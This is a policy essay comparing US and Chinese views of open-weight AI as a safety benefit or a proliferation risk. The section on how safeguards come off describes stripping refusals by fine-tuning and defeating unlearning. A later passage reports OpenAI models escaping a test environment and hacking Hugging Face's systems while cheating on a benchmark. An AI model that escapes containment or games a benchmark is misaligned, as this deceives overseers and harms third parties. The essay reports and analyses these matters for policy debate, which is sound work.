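# Open-source AI as a safety measure or a safety risk in US and Chinese policy

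## What it means to publish a model's weights

Most officials and journalists use "open-source AI" loosely to mean artificial intelligence that anyone may download and run on their own machines. It has become a matter of state policy in China and the United States. Chinese officials promote it as a way to include poorer countries and to free users from foreign suppliers. Many Western specialists in extreme AI risk see the publication of a powerful model as proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people who did not have it. Both camps start from the technical fact that a developer who publishes a model gives up control over it.

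A developer who publishes a model's weights is mostly publishing a very large file of numbers. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers by which the calculation multiplies its inputs. They start out random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights slightly towards values that would have predicted the text better. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the non-profit Open Source Initiative, divides a finished model into its architecture (the plan of the calculation), its parameters, which include the weights, and the inference code that runs it. The architecture and code are comparatively small, and the weights hold the results of the training the developer paid for.

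Someone who has the file and a big enough computer can run the model without an internet connection or an account. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training and can teach the model a language, a company's paperwork or a different manner. It can also remove learned behavior, such as refusing certain requests. The holder can then pass the model on, either unchanged or as a modified version, usually called a derivative. Many derivatives are only compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine.

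### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, meaning that OpenAI keeps control of the weights. People use it through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests to OpenAI's servers and receive answers.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which put the full weights online in late July 2026. Anyone can download, modify, fine-tune and deploy them locally, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot also sells access to the model through its own API, so publishing weights does not stop a developer from running a paid service.

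The Open Source Initiative's strict definition of open source requires a developer to publish the code and "data information" behind a model as well as its weights, so that others can study how the model was made. The American research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes training data along with the weights of its Olmo models, but few other developers do. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of the training data that the definition requires. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, concedes that most of the models it calls "open" are only open-weight. The same is true of the models described in nearly every policy document that uses the phrase "open source".

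The loose use of "open source" matters very little for arguments about misuse, since a person who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and has no use for a description of the training data. It matters more for the claim that openness lets outsiders inspect a model. With the weights alone, they can test how a model behaves and probe its internal workings, but they cannot check what data it was trained on.

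Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe a drift towards more permissive licences. Alibaba restricted some versions of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 models to research, then released Qwen3 in 2025 under a standard licence that allows almost any use. A licence restrains a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does not stop the model from running for someone who ignores the terms.

### What a developer gives up

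A developer can delete the web page that offers a model, but not the copies that other people have made. Hedlin (2026), who wants the American government to spend tens of billions of dollars on open models, concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that they have no "kill switch". In summer 2026, a brief ban cut off overseas access to Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, as Rai (2026) notes in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The ban could take effect and later end because the model was on servers that Anthropic controlled. A similar order could not cut off access to the copies of the open model Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

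Because publishing a model's weights can't be undone, a developer also needs to know more about the model's dangers before release. If researchers find a dangerous ability in a closed model six months after release, the provider can block it the same day. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, and those who want to misuse the ability have the least reason to switch.

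Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the model itself, mainly by teaching it to refuse. They apply others outside the model, on their own servers, using filters to screen requests and answers, systems to divert risky questions, and staff to close accounts. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's documentation for its model, includes some evidence of the second kind in operation. Moonshot ran several rival models through an in-house test of 80 programming tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 13 of the tasks and refused one, and ten tasks triggered a "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are a competitor's figures, published to explain how the interruptions might affect the scores, but they show that such systems intervene often enough to interfere with a benchmark.

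Moonshot can filter what passes through its own API, but a person who runs Kimi K3 on a private server has only the filters they choose to install. The downloaded weights still contain the model's trained refusals, but Hedlin writes that users can often remove them easily. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which can change refusals just as it changes other learned behaviour.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. A closed provider can log every request and look for patterns of abuse. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that after publication, users can run a model on any adequate infrastructure, and no central source has complete information on where it goes. Governments lack this information too. They can count downloads, but Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company may download a model once, copy it across its own machines and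 serve many users, all of which counts as a single download.

Each of these losses for the developer benefits someone else. A hospital that holds the weights can keep patient records on site, and no foreign supplier can switch off its model. Technical fixes therefore do not easily settle the dispute, because a mechanism that could recall a model from criminals could also recall it from the hospital.

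### The limit that hardware sets

Freedom to download a model is of little use without the hardware to run it, and the largest open models need a great deal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores the weights at four bits (half a byte) each, so they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and a computer has to keep practically all of that in fast memory while the model runs. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts and uses 16 of them for any given fragment of text, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory required, because the next fragment may need different experts.

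Running the model requires institutional-scale equipment. Thunder Compute, a cloud vendor, writes that no consumer machine or workstation can run it and that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (chips built for AI) for serving it to customers. Thunder Compute also says that no single server can run the model, but Dell lists one of its data-centre servers, with Nvidia's B300 chips, as compatible.

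Hobbyists lack the hardware to run the biggest models, but a company, government or criminal group with money can buy or rent the chips. People without hardware can also pay a third party to host an open model for them. The host can then see and filter what they do, much as a closed provider could, though a user who dislikes one host's rules can look for another. Hardware is barely a limit for smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which would take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each, small enough for a good home computer.

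### Who publishes, and who downloads

Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Hedlin's list from September 2026 consists of GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. More than a dozen other Chinese organisations also publish models. Outside China, the main publishers include Google, Meta and Nvidia in the United States and Mistral in France. Companies decide whether to publish weights model by model. OpenAI, for example, is best known for closed models but has published the weights of its GPT-OSS series.

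China's lead in downloads of open language models is recent. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 leading open models, describe a European phase that followed the launch of ChatGPT and rested entirely on Mistral, then an American phase built on Meta's Llama. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million, and 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models.

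China's lead is wider among very large models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese account of a summer report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, compares the largest open releases of each month from January to July. The biggest Chinese model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the biggest original American model had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. Most of the American releases above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips.

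Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for much of the Chinese total. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its site in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion. Rai gives that as the figure for six months, while CCPIT calls it the cumulative total across all platforms, which seems more likely given Hugging Face's count.

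Counts of derivatives diverge even more. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. By the end of November the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's fall report. Alibaba had already claimed over 300,000 in August. Alibaba may be including other platforms, but Hugging Face's count is safer to use.

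Western publishers of open models have become more active since the summer. 凤凰网 lists autumn releases from Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Reflection. It reports 2.44 million downloads for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. The same report puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores.

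These download figures are good evidence of which models developers build on, but poor evidence of how far dangerous capabilities have spread. Any request for the file counts as a download, including repeated requests from automated software tests. More importantly, most downloads are of small models. 华尔街见闻 reports that among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for about 1%. Many of the small models are not chatbots, but even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, about three quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A billion downloads of Qwen therefore does not mean a billion copies of a model near the frontier, the highest capability reached at the time. But a group intent on harm needs only one copy of a large model, and a single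 download would not be noticeable in these totals.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Americans and Chinese who discuss whether open models are "safe" may not be discussing the same thing. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. English speakers who work on AI tend to distinguish the two. They mostly use "safety" to mean that a model should not cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control, and "security" to mean protection against an adversary such as a hacker, a spy or a hostile government. Chinese writers can draw the same distinction, but they have to add words, and a translator has to tell from the context whether *rengong zhineng anquan* means "AI safety" or "AI security".

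The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translation can hide a real difference. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English-speaking observers saw the new name as a change of priorities, but the usual Chinese translation is the same for both names. Translating *anquan* into English causes more trouble in the debate over open models. A Chinese official who calls open models good for *anquan* may mean that a country holding the weights need not fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off. If the English version uses "safety", an American reader will look for a claim about bioweapons or runaway systems and find the argument baffling or dishonest.

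Publishing the weights of a powerful model may make people safer by leaving them less dependent on a few suppliers, but it may also endanger them by permanently giving a harmful capability to anyone who wants it. It is unclear whether an international agency could write rules on release that both the US and Chinese governments would accept.

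## The Chinese government's case for open models

Chinese officials were promoting open source in AI before there were any large language models to release. In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council, the country's cabinet, made "open-source and open" one of four basic principles for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The principle covered shared software, joint research between universities and companies, and the sharing of results between military and civilian researchers. The plan also acknowledged that China lagged in high-end chips and core algorithms. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the plan's drafters could not have known that a Google paper from the same summer would lead to today's language models. The 2017 phrase is therefore evidence that Beijing has long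 favoured openness, but not that it had made a decision about releasing model weights.

By 2023 openness had become part of Chinese foreign policy. On 18 October Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative's text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that AI technologies should be available to the public "under open-source terms". It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The ministry did not name the United States, which had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China a year earlier, but Meinhardt and colleagues read this language as a clear reference to American export controls and closed models.

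In the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed on 26 July to build "cross-border open-source communities", lower the thresholds for using AI and let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow freely. The word "non-sensitive" leaves Beijing free to exclude some models from the offer. At that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned more bluntly that monopolies and controls would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

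On 26 August, China's State Council published the second text, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), usually called the "AI+" plan. The Council mostly told ministries and provinces how to put AI into factories, schools, hospitals and offices, but it also described AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and wanted AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible". It encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and the assessment of academic staff.

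Xi made the case in person on 17 July 2026 at the same annual conference in Shanghai, one day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to help poorer countries in order to avoid a "new historical injustice" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). The planning agency issued an action plan the same day. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the agency wants countries to build open-source AI communities together and promises better access to data and computing power.

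Xi's specific pledges were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing models. Neither Xi's speech nor the foreign ministry's two texts mentions weights. "Open source" in these documents covers software, documentation and know-how as well as models, so Beijing could hold back the weights of its strongest models without contradicting any of them.

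### The argument from inclusion

Chinese officials rarely set out their reasoning in steps, but the argument about poorer countries goes roughly like this:

1. AI will drive economic growth and improve public services, so a country without it will fall further behind.
2. Most countries can't afford to train a frontier model.
3. If the few countries and companies that can afford it keep their models to themselves, everyone else will get AI on their terms or not at all.
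4. A published model costs almost nothing to copy, and local developers can adapt it to their own language and industries.
5. Publishing models therefore narrows the "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) between rich and poor countries.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, which is still less than a third of the American one. If Chinese companies struggle to keep up with this spending, most developing countries cannot match it.

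The third premise is overstated, because closed providers want foreign customers and sell access to many of them. But those customers have little say over prices or who may use the service. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks China's offer to protect countries from exclusion is probably more persuasive to countries without frontier labs, which is most of the world.

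The fourth premise is true of the model file but not of the computers needed to run it. Chinese officials know this, which is why both the 2025 and 2026 action plans cover computing power as well as open source. The best-documented adopters also tend not to be poor. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore may have gained a lot, but it is not the kind of country people usually mean when they talk about an "intelligence gap".

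A larger gap lies between the premises and the conclusion. The premises show that poorer countries benefit from models that are cheap, adaptable and good enough for the job, but not that anyone has to publish the most capable models. Strictly, they don't even show that anyone has to publish weights, since a subsidised API with some customisation tools would also spread access. Beijing needs its second argument to get from cheap access to published weights.

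### The argument from resilience

The official texts only hint at this second argument, in their complaints about monopolies and coercion. Chinese legal scholars state it more fully. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, draw it from an article by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei and from remarks that the academic Gu Lingyun made in May 2026 at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court. The steps are:

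1. Governments, banks and armies will come to rely on AI for critical work.
2. Users of a foreign closed model send their data abroad, can't oversee the system, and can lose the service whenever the supplier or its government decides.
3. A domestic closed model solves the problems of data and oversight, but the supplier can still cut off the service.
4. Users who hold the weights can run the model entirely offline and fine-tune it on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off.
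5. A state that wants AI it can rely on must therefore possess the weights.

By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had already built localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. In summer 2026, overseas users briefly lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which is a good example of the second premise.

The argument supports having a copy of a model's weights, but that doesn't require the weights to be published. The Chinese government could order a Chinese company to hand over its weights privately, and a big bank could negotiate a licence to run a closed model on its own machines. Beijing therefore needs published weights for its own resilience less than the argument suggests. The argument is stronger for a small country whose government has no such power over any AI company, because a public download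 may be its only way to get the weights of a good model. How well the weights protect that country depends on what else it has to buy from abroad.

### Openness as a part of *anquan*

Gu described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". In Chinese official thinking this is a matter of *anquan*, because Beijing counts both sovereignty and development as parts of national security, though in an American discussion it might sound like a change of subject from safety to industrial policy. Webster traces the idea to Xi's 2014 formula that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI requires the state to give development and security equal emphasis.

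On this view, open models contribute to *anquan* in two ways. They remove a foreign supplier's power to cut off critical systems, and they help AI spread through the economy, which makes the country stronger. Americans usually describe releasing a powerful model as trading some safety for innovation. A Chinese official can instead see a choice between two risks to *anquan*: publishing the model might help a hacker, and keeping it closed would leave its users dependent.

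The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. In his 2026 speech, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version uses "security", while the China newsletter Sinocism's version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety".

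Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which most listeners would have understood as a criticism of American chip controls. The complaint looks odd because few governments define national security as broadly as China's.

Treating dependence as a security risk doesn't remove the risk of misuse, and the Chinese scholars acknowledge this. Gu noted that nobody can recall published weights or see where they went. A senior engineer at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest Chinese models at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. This is a reasonable answer about threats to China, but it doesn't cover a criminal group that rents a server and attacks a hospital in a third country.

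### What China gains

China's shortage of computing power is probably the most important interest behind the official case for open models. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power and is about two years behind as a result. Luong's figures for individual models show a similar gap. In 2025 the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba did to train Qwen3-Max.

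Publishing weights eases the chip shortage in two ways. First, many users run the model on someone else's machines, so a developer with few chips can use fewer of them to serve customers and more to train the next model. Second, Chinese labs can build on each other's published models without repeating the most expensive stage of training, while developers elsewhere find improvements for free. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), Zhang and Xu call this "intellectual spillover" and openly describe it as a hedge against restrictions on computing power.

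Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adopted it out of necessity. The 2017 plan suggests that China had some preference for openness before the chip controls. Kristy Loke, writing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to events after the plan. After the United States sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. In Loke's account, officials decided to make more of these technologies at home while staying connected to researchers and developers abroad, and open source suited both aims.

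Open models also help create a market for Chinese chips. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. If the weights of a popular model are public, any Chinese chipmaker can adjust its products to run that model well without waiting for the developer's help. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day of its release, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). In August 2025, DeepSeek had already released a model in an unusual data format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips.

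So far this is mostly an ambition. Liang told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production capacity is limited. Graylin heard in Shanghai that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, through partners abroad. Sharma adds that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes only days, so customers don't need to buy Chinese chips to use it.

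Chinese companies also need to overcome foreign distrust. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open releases after seeing how famous DeepSeek became by publishing its R1 model. Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product strategy, told an interviewer in 2025 that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American customer who runs the weights on an American server doesn't have to send any data to China. Foreign customers matter a great deal to these companies. Graylin found that Chinese users pay very little for text models and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad.

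Zhang is the most candid of the Chinese writers about influence over standards, arguing that countries which adopt Chinese models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则) and expects it to work better than exporting the rules on their own. This is plausible, since engineers who learn one family of models tend to keep its tools and formats, and regulators may borrow the tests that came with them. Webster notes that Chinese models also have some political discipline built into their weights, so they carry a few of Beijing's norms directly. But a country that can fine-tune a model can train much of that out, and downloading a model does not oblige a government to copy Chinese law.

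*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds two motives, prestige and a wish to undermine the revenue of American labs. The price difference is large. Luong reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of text) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a widely used index of capability.

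The government seems to have created good conditions for open models and then adopted as national policy what many companies were already doing for their own reasons, rather than directing it all from Beijing under one plan. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had little direct state support, if any, before it became famous. Premier Li invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted attention. The leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models, and Graylin concludes that they publish more for commercial than political reasons. However, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold some of its strongest Qwen models only through its API.

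### Is it only industrial strategy?

Sharma, an American law professor, makes the most developed case that the talk of inclusion is a cover for other interests, comparing open models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Chinese state banks lent poorer countries the money to buy that equipment on terms no private company could match. The countries built their networks around it and later found it very expensive to replace. In the United States, the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural networks reached $4.98 billion.

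Sharma thinks China is repeating this strategy with the prices reversed. The weights are free, and Chinese companies make their money from the cloud services, chips and support around them. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma also argues that countries depend most on the next release, since those that can't train their own models have to go back to their supplier to keep up. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China similarly describes the popularity of Chinese models as a rare chance "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack".

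The best reply starts from Sharma's concession that a ministry that downloads a model can copy it, run it on its own machines and keep it forever. That was never true of a network that needed Huawei's parts and engineers, and it holds whatever Beijing's motives were. The ministry can also hedge, as the developers of South-East Asia's main regional models have done by building on both Chinese and American models. American companies also give models away for commercial reasons, and few people conclude that those models are useless to whoever downloads them. If anything, self-interest makes the Chinese offer more believable than charity would, because China benefits when other countries accept it.

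This reply works for models that are already public but is much weaker for future ones. When officials call AI an international public good, they suggest that the supply will last, but it depends on interests that could change. If Chinese chips became plentiful, or if foreign customers came to trust Chinese APIs, companies would have less reason to release their best models openly. In the same month that Xi spoke in Shanghai, officials were reportedly considering limits on exports of the most advanced models. A country that accepts the official case at face value should probably rely on the models it has already downloaded and not count on getting later ones.

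### Openness alongside control

Webster thinks many observers misread Xi's sentence about open source when they took it as proof that China would keep publishing its models whatever the risk. Openness was the first of the four points in the speech, and the second was that AI must be "secure and controllable". Near the end, Xi called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". In Webster's view, Xi called for both openness and control because the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

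The earlier texts support this reading, since every one of them asks for control as well as openness.

| Text | On openness | On control |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, July 2017 | "open-source sharing" | "safe, reliable, and controllable development" |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs, October 2023 | "under open-source terms" | AI that people can review, monitor and trace |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2025 | "cross-border open-source communities" | "traceability management systems" |
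| State Council, August 2025 | "open-source and accessible" | "categorized and graded management" |
| Xi, July 2026 | "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | "always under human control" |

The difficulty is clearest in the 2023 text, in which the foreign ministry called for AI that is publicly available as open source and can also be monitored and traced. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or trace their use. The ministry may not have had weights in mind, but later texts repeat both demands without explaining how a published model could meet them.

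The word "controllable" (可控) helps to hide the problem because it has several meanings. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes in the DigiChina forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese model running offline in a Chinese ministry is very controllable in the last sense, but a copy on an unknown server abroad is not controllable in the first two. Arcesati also says the 2026 speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though she is not convinced that he means the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do.

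Loke reads the speech differently and sees openness as central to all four points. But she also says it hardly matters whether future Chinese AI is released as open weights, because Beijing's commitment is to sharing AI more broadly. If she is right, the speech is an even weaker guarantee that future Chinese models will be downloadable than Webster's reading suggests.

The government's actions so far are a little more informative than its texts. Webster reasons that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He suggests that officials may feel they have time, because Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months and any new kind of danger should appear in the United States first. Several Chinese experts have made the same point to him. Watching American models for danger is a sensible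 way to decide when to stop publishing weights, provided that someone notices the danger before a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability.

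## The case for treating open weights as proliferation

Western specialists in extreme AI risk are less confident that American models would give Chinese developers enough warning. They want developers everywhere to settle the question before each release. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Sooner or later, a developer will train a model that gives real help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or that people find hard to control.
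2. Once the model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can reverse the publication.
4. The number of people who hold the model then has no limit, and nobody can choose who they are.
5. The developer should therefore not publish the weights of such a model.

The conclusion also depends on two premises that are often unstated. The expected harm of publishing must outweigh the benefits, and withholding the weights must make a difference, which it would not if attackers could get equally good help elsewhere. Most of the serious disagreement is about these premises. Hardly anyone disputes that publication is irreversible. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

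### How safeguards come off

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) described several ways to defeat a published model's safeguards. Some safeguards are a few lines of code that run alongside the weights. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting one line. Fine-tuning away trained refusals takes more work, but Seger and colleagues thought a graduate-level course in machine learning would teach someone enough to do it. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the training examples its customers upload, but nobody inspects the examples people use on their own machines.

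Later research has made the problem look worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most attackers would not have to do this themselves, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

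The most promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning can't easily supply knowledge that the model never learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it. Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model that writes good software has to know how software fails. People can remove the safeguards from today's models, but filtering could change this for some dangers.

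The argument is weaker for loss of control than for misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Closed models can also escape control. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) recounts. A published model is still plausibly more worrying because its developer could not shut down or repair every copy. But this is so far an inference, whereas researchers have repeatedly shown that they can remove safeguards.

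### Who holds the view

In 2023, Seger and colleagues argued that developers should not publish "some highly capable foundation models" of the near future, "at least not initially". This claim was narrower than their critics sometimes suggest. They wrote that open source had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of the time had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They thought a highly capable model might become safe to publish once society had better defences. Until then, developers could release it in stages or give vetted researchers special access.

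They also advised developers to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to matter. Several generations have appeared since then. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which makes a similar argument, concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against mistaking this for evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is surely some evidence about the models already published, though much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

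*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing the field has to an official scientific consensus. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report says that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning them. It does not call for a ban, and says that the benefits of openness might well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

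The word "proliferation" is more common among national security specialists. In June 2026, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, named "proliferation and dependency" as one of two ways in which Chinese AI threatens the United States, along with direct use by the Chinese state. A month later, CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) connected proliferation with the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities. If a government sets the threshold in the wrong place, an open model that passes can spread around the world before anyone corrects the mistake.

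Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the most prominent sceptic of open frontier models among the heads of leading laboratories. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote in July that his company had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", which is also how China's State Council describes AI. He thinks open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed models, and he proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that the tests, rather than a decision made in advance, should show whether open models pose an increased risk.

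The view also has support outside the West. Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, accept nearly every premise of the argument. Their framework sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

### Who gains from closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to models that only they control, and in July both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that successful open models could make AI more of a commodity and reduce the two companies' profit margins. It also reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other critics warn of "regulatory capture", meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from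 competitors.

Commercial interest does not predict everyone's position, though. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, but they signed the industry letter in favour of open weights within days of its publication, while Anthropic did not. OpenAI had been warning officials about powerful open models earlier the same week, so it may have signed more because the letter was broad than because it had changed its mind. Nvidia, which helped to lead the campaign for open models, also has a commercial interest, because it sells more chips whenever another model becomes popular.

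The argument, including its premises about safeguards and irreversibility, doesn't depend on the word of companies with a financial interest in it. Most of Seger's co-authors worked at universities and research institutes. Z.ai's participation is stronger evidence, because the company has built its reputation on open releases and would have to hold back its own models. Readers should still discount what both Anthropic's chief executive and Nvidia write about open models.

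### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the most direct use of the nuclear comparison. It starts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through which rival powers cooperated to keep bomb material away from terrorists. It proposes that states do the same for AI by securing the chips, research and weights, and by building safeguards into the models people use.

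Publishing a model's weights resembles a government's acquisition of a nuclear bomb in that it is hard to reverse and each new holder adds a separate danger. The comparison is weaker on physical grounds. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take years to produce in large, conspicuous plants, and a thief who takes some leaves the owner with less. Anyone can copy a file of weights at almost no cost, and the owner keeps the original. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws the same contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and models that spread cheaply after release.

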